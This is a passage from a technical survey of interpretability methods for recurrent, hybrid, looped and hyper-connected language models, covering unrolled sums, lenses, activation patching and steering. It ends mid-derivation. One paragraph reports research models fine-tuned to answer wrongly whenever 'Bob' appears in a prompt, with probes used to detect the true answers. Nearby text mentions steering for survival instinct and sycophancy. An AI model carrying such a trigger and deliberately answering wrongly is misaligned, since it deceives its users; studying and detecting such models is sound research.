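RWKV, another recurrent design, alternates MLP-like blocks with blocks that use a form of *linear attention*. Linear attention drops the softmax so that a running matrix can hold the sum over past tokens.

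### The sum over depth

Let xₗ be the stream at token t before block l. The update is

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + W(gₜ ⊙ yₜ)

This update has the same form as the transformer's, so the unrolled sum again has a coefficient of one on the embedding and on every write. Additivity and persistence over depth therefore hold exactly. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso rely on additivity when they patch a single connection from layer i to layer j. They subtract layer i's write from layer j's input and add the write that layer i made on another prompt, which makes sense only if the input is a sum. *mHC-SSM* (Mutlu, Doğan and Tuncer, 2026) starts from the same update and adds hyper-connections to it.

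Older recurrent networks lack this sum across layers. An LSTM, the standard recurrent design before transformers, also updates a state by scaling the old content and adding new content. But in an ordinary stack of LSTM layers, each layer receives only the output of the layer below, so the embedding is not added into the top layer's input. An LSTM therefore has something like a residual stream across tokens but not across layers, and the logit lens has no obvious meaning for its middle layers.

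Mamba's blocks still communicate only through the streams, in the sense that no block reads another block's state. Each layer's state is a function of the streams that have entered that layer so far, so an analyst who has all those streams can recompute it, much as Qasim and colleagues recomputed the key-value cache. But each cache entry comes from the stream at one position, while the state blends all the positions. Once a model has discarded the old streams, an analyst therefore can't edit its record of one past token by overwriting a single entry.

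### From recurrence to token-to-token weights

Substituting the recurrence into itself gives an unrolled sum over tokens:

yₜ = Σₛ wₜₛuₛ, where wₜₛ = Cₜ(AₜAₜ₋₁…Aₛ₊₁)Bₛ

The sum runs over all tokens s up to t. The weight wₜₛ measures how much token s contributes to the output at token t, as an attention weight does. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) describes the Mamba-2 version as an associative memory, where each token stores a value uₛ under a key Bₛ and a later token retrieves it with a query Cₜ. In Mamba-2, all the coordinates of a head share one weight for each pair of tokens, so the head has a single pattern, like an attention head. In the original Mamba, each coordinate has its own pattern.

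If A, B, C and the gate are frozen at their values on one input, the block's write is exactly the sum of one term per source token, W(gₜ ⊙ wₜₛuₛ), and the direct term. Multiplying each term by the unembedding extends direct logit attribution to individual tokens. Elhage and colleagues froze attention patterns in the same way, and the same limits apply here.

The weights differ from attention weights in three ways. No softmax acts on them, so they can be negative and need not add up to one. Although there is a weight for every pair of tokens, a state with N numbers per coordinate has room for at most N linearly independent keys, so the stored values start to mix beyond N tokens. Each weight also depends on all the steps between its two tokens.

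For example, if the state is a single number, B and C equal one, and A is 0.9 at every token, about 12% of a token's contribution remains after 20 tokens.

| Tokens since the write | A always 0.9 | A always 0.99 | A is 0.9, except for one step of 0.1 ten tokens back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.014 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.61 | 0.0006 |

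In the last column, one small value of A reduces the weight of every earlier token tenfold, even if only one of them should be forgotten. An attention head can ignore one token and still read the tokens before it at full strength. A Mamba block reduces the problem by having many states with different decay rates, but within each state, a decay step still scales the contributions of all earlier tokens by the same factor.

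*Gated delta networks*, which the Qwen3.5 models use, can forget more selectively. They subtract what the state already holds under a key before they write a new value there:

Sₜ = aₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

Here S is the state as a matrix, k is the key, v is the value, a is the decay and β is the strength of the write. If two tokens have the same key of length one and β is one, the second value replaces the first, whereas Mamba's rule would leave a mixture. One can still unroll this recurrence into weights on earlier tokens, but each token's weight now depends on whether later tokens reused its key.

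The unrolled weights can be more informative than the parameters behind them. In Mamba-3, each step can write a mixture of the current token's input, weighted by λ, and the previous token's, weighted by 1 − λ. Models trained with λ fixed at one half are almost as good as models that learn it, with perplexities of 15.76 and 15.72 in the original Mamba-3 study. But *Rethinking Mamba-3 Integration Rules* (Chang, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) found that resetting λ to one half in one early layer in each of four released models lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, by 9 to 20 percentage points.

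The explanation is the weight a head gives to the current token, λₜΔₜ(Bₜ·Cₜ). Many early heads forget within two tokens, and in models that Chang and colleagues trained from scratch, such heads put most of their weight on the previous token, so the current token's weight has to be small. Training kept it small by pushing λ towards zero where λ was learned, and by making B and C nearly perpendicular where λ was fixed at one half. Resetting a learned λ after training makes the weight too large, because B and C are aligned in those heads. In the 443-million-parameter model, changing only the current token's weight lowered the score by 18.9 points, and the full reset lowered it by 18.8.

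These early heads function much like previous-token heads in a transformer, but comparing values of λ across models would not reveal the similarity.

### New places to intervene

To test whether information travels from token s to token t in a transformer, an analyst can set one attention weight to zero. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, found the equivalent difficult in Mamba. The convolution mixes token s into the inputs of the next few tokens, and a non-linear function acts on the mixture before it enters the state, so subtracting wₜₛuₛ doesn't remove everything that came from token s. They instead replaced token s's input to the convolution with an average value, which blocks its route to all later tokens in that layer, not just the route to t.

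Other interventions need sites that a transformer doesn't have.

| Site | What changing it affects |
| --- | --- |
| One slice of the convolution | What a token passes to a neighbour one or two places later |
| Input to the recurrence, uₜ | What one token stores in the state |
| State between two tokens | Everything that later tokens can learn from earlier ones in that layer, except through the convolution |
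| Gate, gₜ | What the block writes to the stream at one token, with the state unchanged |
| Step size, Δₜ | How far one token overwrites the state |

Patching the residual stream still works. *Refit the Probe* (2026) patched the stream of a fine-tuned Mamba-130M at the answer position, just before the last block. This recovered 97.5% of the logit difference on a parity task, even though the earlier positions kept their corrupted values. By that depth, the relevant information had already moved from the earlier tokens to the answer position, but a stream patch can't show how it got there.

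*Beyond State Capacity* (2026) combined the two approaches to study why Mamba often fails to retrieve an answer when the question comes long before the relevant text. It replaced the gates that control the state update with their values from a "flagged" version of the input. Accuracy rose a little with each additional layer patched across a continuous range. Patching the token's whole representation gave nearly the same curve, even though this also changes B and C, so the faulty gates probably account for most of the failure.

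Interventions with the same name can differ between versions of Mamba. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) set the step size to zero in heads that respond to the marker at the start of a text. In its Mamba-1 experiments, this removed the entire step, so the token had no effect on the state. In Mamba-2, it removed only the part that depends on the input, and a learned constant still produced a step. Changing the step size in Mamba-2 had little effect on those heads' contribution, but removing their output had a large effect. Studies of these models need to specify both the head and the exact point of intervention.

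### Lenses and steering in 2024

The first transfer studies tested whether tools made for transformers work on recurrent models. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, 2024) pointed out that the logit lens and tuned lens need only residual blocks that normalise their input, which Mamba and RWKV have. They trained tuned lenses for three Mamba models of 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters and for a 3-billion-parameter RWKV. As in transformers, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth.

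The logit lens did especially badly in Mamba's early layers, where it mostly returned the token the model had just read. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's use of one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. Recurrence is not the cause, since the lens did much better at the same depth in RWKV, which is also recurrent but has separate matrices.

To steer the models, Paulo and colleagues averaged the difference between a model's activations on answers that show a behaviour and on answers that don't, then added the resulting vector to the residual stream. They tested seven behaviours with two-choice questions. In Mamba 2.8B, steering changed the probability of the chosen behaviour by at most 0.15, for survival instinct. In BTLM-3B, a transformer pretrained on the same data, the largest change was 0.2, for hallucination. Steering barely changed sycophancy in either model. Both maxima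 are high estimates because they come from the best layer for each steering strength.

They also added vectors to the recurrent state. In one demonstration, they computed a vector from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English" and added it to RWKV's state once, just before the model's reply. The model then wrote its story about a dog in French. With a transformer, analysts normally add the vector at every generated token. A vector added once to the state fades at the same rate as the rest of the state's content, so the French may have lasted because some states decay slowly, or because French text tends to continue in French. Steering the stream and the state together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, probably because a change to the stream already alters the state.

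A third test used models that Paulo and colleagues had fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes on the stream, trained on easy questions that mentioned "Alice" instead, could still pick out the right answers to hard "Bob" questions. The area under their ROC curve was above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. Probes on a similar transformer behaved much the same.

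### Finding facts and names in Mamba

Sharma and colleagues looked for where Mamba-2.8B recalls facts such as the sport that Michael Jordan played. They ran the model on a prompt about a different athlete, restored one activation at a time from the Jordan prompt, and measured how far the probability of "basketball" recovered. Averaged over 400 facts, restoring the residual stream had a strong effect at the last token of the subject's name in early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. Researchers had already seen this pattern in transformers.

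Mamba adds up its blocks' outputs over depth as a transformer does, but its blocks did not show the transformer's separate roles for attention and MLPs. In the transformer Pythia-2.8B, MLP outputs matter at the subject's last token and not at the end of the prompt. No component of Mamba showed this pattern. The output of the recurrence mattered mainly at the end of the prompt, as attention output does, but the gate had very weak effects at the subject, and the block's complete write mattered at both places.

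Sharma and colleagues could still edit facts in Mamba by making small changes to one matrix at a time, so that the model gave a new answer for one subject. They tested this on 2,000 facts. Editing any of the three large matrices in a Mamba block worked over a range of layers, and editing the output matrix W gave the best overall results. They also approximated the step from subject to answer with a single affine map for each of 26 relations. In 10 relations, the map gave the right answer for more than half of the facts, compared with 11 relations in Pythia.

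Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied how a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters completes prompts that introduce three friends, such as Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, and end with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The model should continue with "Lucas". They found that layer 39 was a bottleneck. When they allowed only a few layers to move task information between tokens, every minimal set of layers that still let the model do the task included layer 39.

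Patching individual slices of the convolution showed that layer 39 moves each name forward by one position before storing it in the state. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then edited the input to the recurrence at that next position, subtracting the average vector for one name and adding the average for another. This changed the model's preference to the new name more than 95% of the time. The vectors were interchangeable among the first three names in the prompt, but much less so between these and the repeated names in the second sentence, which implies that some earlier layer had marked the repeats.

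Layer 39 is only part of the circuit, and other work suggests that Mamba's computations are often more spread out. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) scored the circuits it found with sparse autoencoders at 0.72 for necessity but only 0.58 for sufficiency, and concluded that no single circuit is sufficient.

### Features shared with transformers

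Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared the contents of the streams directly in *Towards Universality*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the stream after every layer of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which have streams of the same width and were trained on the same text. They then matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with its own over a million tokens.

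| Comparison | Mean of the best correlations |
| --- | --- |
| Pythia features with Mamba features | 0.74 |
| Pythia features with features of a Pythia trained from another random seed | 0.76 |
| Two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation between features only slightly more than changing the random seed did. Matching features also tended to appear at the same relative depth. Individual neurons showed almost no similarity between the two models, which suggests that such comparisons work better on the residual stream than inside a block. The highest correlations came mostly from simple features, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark, so the average is weaker evidence about complex features.

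A more recent comparison adds little support. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj et al., 2026) reports that 99.98% of Mamba-130M's features align with a feature of Pythia-70M. Two features count as aligned if the tokens on which both are active make up more than 35% of the tokens on which either is. The best match in the study had an overlap of only 41%, and the paper gives no baseline for unrelated features. Two independent features that were each active on 57% of tokens would have an overlap of 40% by chance.

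Wang and colleagues also traced how Mamba copies a repeated sequence, which induction heads do in transformers. Given A B … A, the model should predict B. Most of the effect ran through the state of layer 17. The convolution in that layer combined A and B and stored them in the state at the token after B, and the model retrieved them at the second A. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the same one-token shift in a larger Mamba on a different task. A transformer uses a previous-token head in one layer to associate B with the token before it and an induction head in a later layer to look B up, whereas a single Mamba block can do both with its convolution and state. Neither group could explain why the shift occurs.

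### Hybrids of recurrence and attention

Since 2024, designers have increasingly combined recurrence with attention. Most layers of a hybrid are recurrent, which reduces the computation needed for long texts, and a few attention layers provide exact access to earlier tokens. Qwen3.5 has one attention layer for every three gated delta layers, and two of IBM's Granite 4.0 models have four attention layers out of 40. The largest example is Kimi K3, which has 69 linear layers and 24 attention layers, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026). Kimi K3 also uses attention residuals, so its residual stream is not the ordinary sum of layer outputs.

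Hybrids of attention and gated delta layers can do things that neither type of layer does well alone. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes a task in which the model must work out whether a count is odd or even and use the result to decide what to retrieve. If numerical precision stays fixed as the input grows, a hybrid needs only a constant number of written intermediate steps. Attention alone needs a number that grows polynomially with the input, and gated delta layers alone can't solve the task in a constant number of steps.

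Earlier research had mostly credited retrieval in hybrids to their attention layers. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied what the recurrent layers contribute. Each prompt contains eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and a question about one of them. In Qwen3.5-9B, the answer first becomes available at attention layer 19. They took two prompts with the same pairs but different questions. At the final token only, they copied the output of the three recurrent layers just before layer 19 from the first prompt to the second. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases. Copying the output of other groups of recurrent layers never had this effect.

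To separate the stream from the state, Zeng and colleagues also ran both prompts up to the second-last token, copied the states of the same three layers from one run to the other, and let the model process the receiving prompt's own final token. This also redirected the answer 99% of the time, while copying the stream that enters those layers at the final token never did. Information about which item the question asked about had reached that point through the recurrent state, so patching only the final token's stream there would have missed it.

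They also recomputed layer 19's attention with either its queries or its keys taken from a run without the three recurrent layers. Changing the queries sharply reduced its preference for the right pair, while changing the keys made little difference. So the recurrent layers help form the query that attention uses for the lookup.

Removing those layers' contribution, by contrast, left accuracy at 100%. Layer 19's attention to the right pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but later attention layers found the answer instead. Smaller models had less of this redundancy, and the same removal cut accuracy to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B. In Qwen3.5-27B, several groups of layers contributed, and only copying them together redirected the answer.

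The mechanism carried over between different kinds of recurrence. Zeng and colleagues removed the corresponding layers from a Granite model, which uses Mamba-2, and inserted Qwen's gated delta layers. They fitted linear maps on paired activations to translate between the two models' streams. Accuracy was 92% with Qwen's layers, 1% with nothing in their place and 24% with a linear map alone. In the larger pair of models, the transfer from Qwen to Granite reached 94%, but the reverse reached only 46%, compared with 75% for the intact model at the same depth.

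Kale and colleagues studied two-step questions. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model asked where the ball is must find "Alice" before "garden". They copied the final token's stream from one story into another that put Alice somewhere else. If the model then gave Alice's location in the new story, the stream had carried her name for a further lookup; if it gave the old location, the stream had already carried the answer.

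In all twelve models tested, the key's effect peaked just before a layer containing attention and fell as the stream passed through it. In the hybrid Nemotron-H, four of the 28 layers that move information between tokens are attention layers, and these four accounted for 95% of the change from key to answer. A linear probe could still read the key from the stream afterwards, so the key had persisted, as expected from the unrolled sum. In Nemotron-H, however, the remaining layers no longer used it to produce an answer.

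The recurrent layers after the last attention layer can sometimes also look up information. Kale and colleagues replaced the states of these layers with states from a prompt in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In Nemotron-H, this multiplied the odds of Alice's new location against her old one by 2.7 on average. It usually didn't change the model's top prediction, because attention had already made the old answer much more likely. Four of the seven hybrids they tested showed the effect.

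Architecture alone doesn't determine which hybrids do this. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 showed the effect, but Nano-12B-v2, which NVIDIA pruned and distilled to make it, did not. Nemotron-H didn't show it when the answers were numbers instead of places. An analyst who patches only a hybrid's streams and attention heads may therefore miss a working retrieval route, and has to test the recurrent states separately for each model and task.

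## Models that run the same layers repeatedly

A *looped* or *depth-recurrent* transformer applies a group of layers several times to each token's stream, with the same weights on every pass, which adds depth without adding parameters. Mamba, by contrast, is recurrent over tokens. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) distinguishes the number of distinct layers in the loop, L, from the effective depth, RL, where R is the number of passes.

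Most of the interpretability work concerns two models, Ouro and Huginn. Ouro, from ByteDance, runs its whole stack of 24 or 48 layers four times. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, has two opening layers (the *prelude*), four looped layers and two closing layers (the *coda*). Its training used a random number of passes, 32 on average. Ouro's input enters once, and each later pass receives only the previous pass's output. Huginn starts its loop from random noise and feeds in the prelude's output again on every pass. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, call Ouro's design a carry loop and Huginn's a re-read loop.

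### Unrolling over passes

Let xᵣ be the stream at the start of pass r, and wᵣ the sum of everything the looped blocks write during that pass. The simplest loop is

xᵣ₊₁ = xᵣ + wᵣ, so x_R = x₀ + w₀ + w₁ + … + w_R₋₁

Each wᵣ splits into one write per block, so additivity and persistence hold exactly. The looped models in *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) have this form, with eight pre-LN layers that run twice. When unrolled, they compute the same sum as a 16-layer transformer whose last eight layers reuse the weights of the first eight.

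The residual stream can still be a sum when a model receives its input again on each pass. The recurrent models in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) start the stream at zero and add the embedding E before each pass. If the looped blocks are ordinary residual blocks, then after R passes the stream is R·E plus everything the blocks wrote.

Other models use an adapter, a learned matrix that combines the old stream with the re-injected input e. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) converts finished models such as Llama-3.2-1B into looped ones, and these retrofitted models have such an adapter. Splitting it into a part A for the stream and a part B for the input gives

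xᵣ₊₁ = A xᵣ + B e + wᵣ

x_R = Aᴿx₀ + Σᵣ Aᴿ⁻¹⁻ʳ(B e + wᵣ)

A and B don't depend on the input, so this decomposition is exact without freezing any coefficients at the pass boundaries. But each coefficient is now a matrix, which can change a write's direction as well as shrink it, so writes persist within a pass but not between passes.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) measured a spectral radius between 0.45 and 0.52 for the matrix A in three retrofitted models. The spectral radius sets how fast a vector eventually shrinks when it is multiplied by A repeatedly. If A multiplied every direction by 0.48, a write from the first of eight passes would end with 0.6% of its original length. The input doesn't fade this way, because every pass supplies it again.

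Normalisation between passes has the effects already described for post-LN models, and the analyst has to freeze a scale at each boundary. Blayney and colleagues list where four models apply it:

| Model | Layers before, in and after the loop | Stream within a pass | Stream between passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ouro-1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | Plain sum of normalised writes | Normalised |
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | Normalised after every write | Normalised, then combined with the input by an adapter |
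| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | Plain sum | Combined with the input by an adapter |
| Parcae-770M | 6, 6, 6 | Plain sum | Each coordinate scaled, input added |

Giving up some persistence can keep these models stable when they run more passes than in training. Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae in which a single number, ρ, replaces A. With ρ at 1, which preserves the old stream in full, the stream kept growing and perplexity rose once the model ran more passes than in training. With ρ at 0.25, the stream's size and the perplexity both stayed stable. A plain sum can still suit a model that always runs the same few passes, since the same group trained small pre-LN models with four passes and had no trouble with stability.

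### A component is a layer on a pass

In a looped model, "head 3 of layer 9" refers to several computations, because that head runs on every pass and reads a different stream each time. Each term of the unrolled sum must therefore be identified by both layer and pass, such as layer 9 on pass 2. The set of terms can also vary, since Huginn's users choose the number of passes when they run it, and Ouro has a trained gate that can stop the loop early.

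Running the three-block worked example twice shows why an analyst has to split attribution by pass. Suppose the head adds (0, 2) on both passes. The first pass ends at (3, 2), as before. On the second pass, the head moves the stream to (3, 4), the first MLP adds (3, −3) and the second MLP adds (5, 5). The stream ends at (11, 6), with a logit of 28. If the model halves the stream between passes, the stream ends at (6, 3.5), with a logit of 15.5.

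| Source | Plain loop, pass 1 | Plain loop, pass 2 | Halved between passes, pass 1 | Halved between passes, pass 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | 2 | | 1 | |
| Attention head | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| First MLP | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Second MLP | 3 | 15 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

Reporting only a total for the second MLP, 18 in the plain loop, would hide that the same weights contributed five times as much on the second pass as on the first. Deleting the MLP's weights removes both writes, while deleting one write leaves the other pass running, and its output can change in response. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, also warn that a standard activation recorder keeps only the last pass's activations and raises no error.

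Virtual weights change in the opposite way, because one matrix now describes many connections. In a plain loop with four passes, the matrix from an earlier layer to a later one covers ten connections, four within a pass and six from one pass to a later one. Connections also run backwards, from a late layer to an early layer on a later pass, and the matrix for each such pair of layers covers six connections. With an adapter, the virtual weights include one factor of A for each boundary between passes that the connection crosses, so each distance between passes has its own matrix.

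A block can also read what it wrote on an earlier pass. In the example, the second MLP reads the first coordinate and adds to it, so its virtual weight with itself is +1. Its activation on the second pass is 5, of which 1 comes directly from what it wrote on the first. The first MLP subtracts from the coordinate it reads, so its virtual weight with itself is −1 and it tends to switch itself off. In an ordinary transformer, these products don't correspond to any connection, because each block runs only once. Relaxed Recursive Transformers, which *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) uses as a baseline, add a small adapter to the weights for each pass, so the analyst has to compute virtual weights separately for each pair of passes.

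The loop also adds to what the model stores. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) defines the state after a pass as the streams together with the keys and values that each attention layer wrote on that pass. The keys and values still come from the streams, so the single-channel property holds, but an analyst needs the streams from every pass to rebuild the cache. The caches from different passes are not interchangeable. Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) recounts a test by Ouro's developers in which decoding with only the first pass's cache cut accuracy on GSM8K from 78.9% to 18.7%, while keeping only the last pass's cache barely lowered it.

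### The same weights can do different things

One pass through a looped model's layers does not always correspond to one step of an algorithm. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested small models that had to follow eight links through a graph. A single trained model moved one node per pass on some inputs and two on others.

They then froze such a model and trained a linear map to alter the stream just before one extra pass. One map made the pass advance by one node in 99.6% of cases, up from 48.2% without it. Another made it advance by two nodes in 98.2% of cases. Much of the effect came from changes in attention. In a version of Ouro-2.6B fine-tuned to track a letter as it changes hands, Wu and colleagues copied the attention patterns of sixteen heads from a steered run into an unsteered one. This raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 248 out of 256.

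Olszowiec and colleagues, by contrast, found that attention heads keep their roles across passes in all eight looped models they examined. Both findings can hold if a head attends in the same general way on each pass while the incoming stream determines which token it attends to. Training also affects how much a model does in each pass. The small models in *Inside the Loop* (2026) mostly performed about one step per pass when they had enough passes, and several steps per pass when they had too few.

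### Decoding Huginn

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for unwritten reasoning steps in Huginn's stream. They ran 16 passes, or 68 layers in all, and decoded the stream after each layer with both the ordinary logit lens and the *coda lens*, which first sends the stream through Huginn's two closing layers.

On 100 arithmetic questions, the logit lens and the coda lens gave opposite results. The logit lens returned mostly numbers after the first three looped layers, but words like "friendships" and "impulse" after the fourth. The coda lens returned numbers almost every time after the fourth layer and almost never after the first two, where it gave words like "answer". The pattern repeated on every pass, so readings rose and fell instead of improving smoothly with depth.

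Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer's output differs because it has to work as input to both the next pass and the coda. The coda lens's failures are unsurprising, since the coda normally receives only the fourth layer's output. The logit lens's success after the first three layers is harder to explain, and may not hold for other text. On eight chat prompts, Wang and Reid found that the logit lens gave the actual next token its highest probability after the *last* looped layer of each pass. The studies used different prompts and measures, which may account for the conflict.

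Lu and colleagues tested whether Huginn reasons in steps, using 67 questions it answered correctly, such as 2 × 3 + 1. If it did, 6 should become likely before 7. Instead, the probabilities of both the intermediate result and the final answer rose quickly in the first few passes, with the final answer ahead. In most examples, the intermediate result overtook it at around the sixth pass. Without written reasoning, increasing the number of passes from four to 32 raised accuracy on GSM8K only from 3.1% to 4.9%. Accuracy was 24.9% when the model wrote out its reasoning.

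This is weak evidence about looped models in general, because Huginn got only 19% of the simple arithmetic questions right and may have computed few intermediate steps to find. In the small models studied in *Inside the Loop*, linear probes did decode the intermediate steps, and activation patching showed that the models used them.

### Whether the stream settles

The loop has reached a fixed point when the stream is the same after a pass as before it. The stream still changes during the pass, so each layer has its own fixed point and the stream follows the same closed path every time. Blayney and colleagues ran four models for 128 passes and measured how far the stream at each layer was from its final value. Huginn, retrofitted Llama and Parcae converged quickly, but Ouro-1.4B kept drifting.

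Olszowiec and colleagues used a looser test over fewer passes, counting a token as settled if its late steps were less than a quarter as long as its early ones. Between 98% and 100% of tokens settled in the re-read loops. Among the carry loops, the share was 93% to 96% in Ouro-2.6B but only 10% to 19% in Ouro-1.4B, so settling depends on more than re-injecting the input. Blayney and colleagues found that about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens on GSM8K never reach a fixed point, and some of these orbit instead. In *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026), a model that tracks whether a count is odd or even returns to nearly the same state every four passes.

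Attribution by pass has to be read differently when the stream converges. At a fixed point, every pass writes the same vector w. If an adapter halves the stream before each pass, the last pass contributes w to the final stream, the one before it w/2, and the one before that w/4. The last pass gets about half of the credit even though all the passes did the same thing. In a plain loop, the stream can settle only if the writes within each pass cancel out, so attribution would produce large terms of opposite sign.

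The prediction often stops changing long before the last pass. Olszowiec and colleagues found that in six of the eight models, 76% to 89% of answer tokens already had their final top prediction after the first pass, compared with 33% in Huginn. The remaining tokens still matter, since according to *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026), predictions from the first pass alone score 4.0 to 23.7 percentage points below the final ones, averaged over seven benchmarks.

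### Moving a lens or probe between passes

Ouro's training applies the output head at the end of every pass, so the logit lens works well at those points. Wang and Reid found that the lens's top prediction after the third pass matched the model's final prediction for 92% of tokens. The lens is much less accurate within a pass. Blayney and colleagues found that its accuracy fell in the early layers of Ouro's later passes and then recovered, as if each pass first changes the stream from the form that suits the output head into a different one.

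Wang and Reid fitted Jacobian lenses to Ouro-2.6B and Huginn, treating each layer on each pass as a separate layer. A lens aimed at Ouro's final output produced mostly punctuation for the first three passes, but lenses aimed at the end of each pass produced meaningful content from the second pass on. For a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the first pass produced words such as "footwear" and the second produced "Italy".

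Lenses for the same layer on different passes were very similar. In Huginn, two independently fitted sets had a cosine similarity of 0.9991, which fell to 0.43 when the researchers misaligned them by one pass. In Ouro, the average similarity was 0.885, compared with 0.555 for random pairs. Wang and Reid conclude that a lens fitted on one pass also works on the others, exactly in Huginn and approximately in Ouro.

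Kirin tested the transfer more directly, using linear probes to rank candidate answers by quality in a version of Ouro-2.6B with extra reasoning training. Probes trained on pass 2 or 3 worked on pass 4 with no measurable loss, but those trained on pass 1 lost 0.11 to 0.21 in accuracy there. The reverse test suggests that a change of coordinates is not the cause, because at two of the three layers tested, a probe trained on pass 4 did about as well on pass 1 as one trained on pass 1. The simplest explanation, as Kirin argues, is that the first pass holds the same information weakly, so a probe trained on it estimates the direction badly.

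Content can change between passes even when the passes share coordinates. In Ouro, "Italy" was readable in the middle layers of both the second and the third pass, but the averaged linear map from one to the other lost it. Wang and Reid attribute this to the training at the end of each pass, which makes the model convert its intermediate results into a prediction that the next pass has to reinterpret. In a looped model, then, coordinates are shared mainly by the same layer on different passes, while neighbouring layers within a pass can differ sharply, as in Huginn.

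Researchers do not seem to have tested yet whether a sparse autoencoder trained on one pass works on another pass. Kirin's results suggest training it on a later pass or on all passes.

### Intervening on one pass

Wang and Reid also replaced one concept with another in the middle of a computation and counted how often the answer changed to match. In Ouro, swapping on passes 2 to 4 worked in 38% of trials, close to the 42% for Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer. Swapping on a single pass worked in 21% to 29%. After a swap on pass 2 alone, the new answer typically rose to seventh place, then sank as later passes restored the original. A swap on pass 4 alone came too late, because the original answer was already well established.

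For the same reason, an ablation on one pass can wrongly suggest that a concept played no part there. Removing a single concept's direction on Ouro's second pass never changed a correct answer, because later passes could repair the deletion. They could not repair the removal of ten directions on the same pass, which left only 14% of the answers correct.

Huginn recomputes its answer from the re-injected input on every pass instead of carrying it forward in the stream. An answer such as "Tokyo" stays readable from the second or third pass to the sixteenth. Wang and Reid tested whether the stream was preserving it by replacing the re-injected input partway through with that of another prompt, leaving the stream alone. The output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when the replacement began after twelve passes, and the old answer faded within about two passes.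 To steer such a model, a researcher has to alter the re-injected input or intervene close to the last pass, because the loop soon overwrites a vector added to the stream earlier.

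## How hyper-connections update several residual streams

*Hyper-connections* give each token several parallel residual streams, usually four, whereas a looped model keeps one. The model learns how each block reads from the streams, how it writes to them and how they mix. The attention blocks and MLPs are unchanged, and the streams are still sums of earlier writes, but the weight of a write now varies across the later blocks that read it.

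### Reading, writing and mixing

*Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues at ByteDance, 2024) proposed the design to avoid the trade-off between pre-LN, whose later blocks add little, and post-LN, whose early blocks get little training signal. Both placements fix in advance how strongly a block's output is weighted relative to what is already in the stream. Hyper-connections let the model learn this weighting.

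Let X be a matrix with one row per stream, so n streams of width d make an n × d matrix. The update is

Xₗ₊₁ = H_res Xₗ + H_postᵀ Fₗ(H_pre Xₗ)

Each block has its own version of the three H matrices:

- The *read map*, H_pre, holds n weights. It combines the streams into one vector of width d, which the block takes as input.
- The *write map*, H_post, holds n weights that set how much of the block's output each stream receives.
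- The *mixer*, H_res, is an n × n matrix that replaces each stream with a weighted combination of all of them.

With one stream and every weight equal to one, the hyper-connection update is the standard residual update. In the version that most later work builds on, each weight is a learned constant plus a term the model computes from the current streams, so the weight varies from token to token.

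At the start of training, the model behaves as a pre-LN transformer. It copies the embedding into every stream, the mixers are identity matrices, and each block reads one stream and writes its full output to all of them, so the streams stay identical. They can then diverge during training. Hyper-connections add little arithmetic (13.38 billion operations per token instead of 13.36 billion in a 7-billion-parameter model), but moving the wider streams through memory takes time. In a 1-billion-parameter model, four streams lowered the loss from 2.811 to 2.781, while a single stream with learnable weights raised it slightly to 2.819.

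The weights can also change which blocks are connected. If an attention block writes only to stream A and the next MLP reads only stream B, the MLP doesn't receive the attention output, as in a parallel layer. Zhu and colleagues point out that sequential and parallel layouts are both special cases of their design, and that a model can blend the two differently for each token. The order of the blocks therefore no longer determines which blocks can read each other's output.

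### The unrolled sum

For block l, let rₗ be the read map, wₗ the write map as a column, Mₗ the mixer and uₗ the block's output. Substituting the update into itself gives

X_L = M_L₋₁…M₀X₀ + Σₖ M_L₋₁…Mₖ₊₁wₖuₖ

Every write passes through all the later mixers. Applying block j's read map shows how much of block k's output reaches it:

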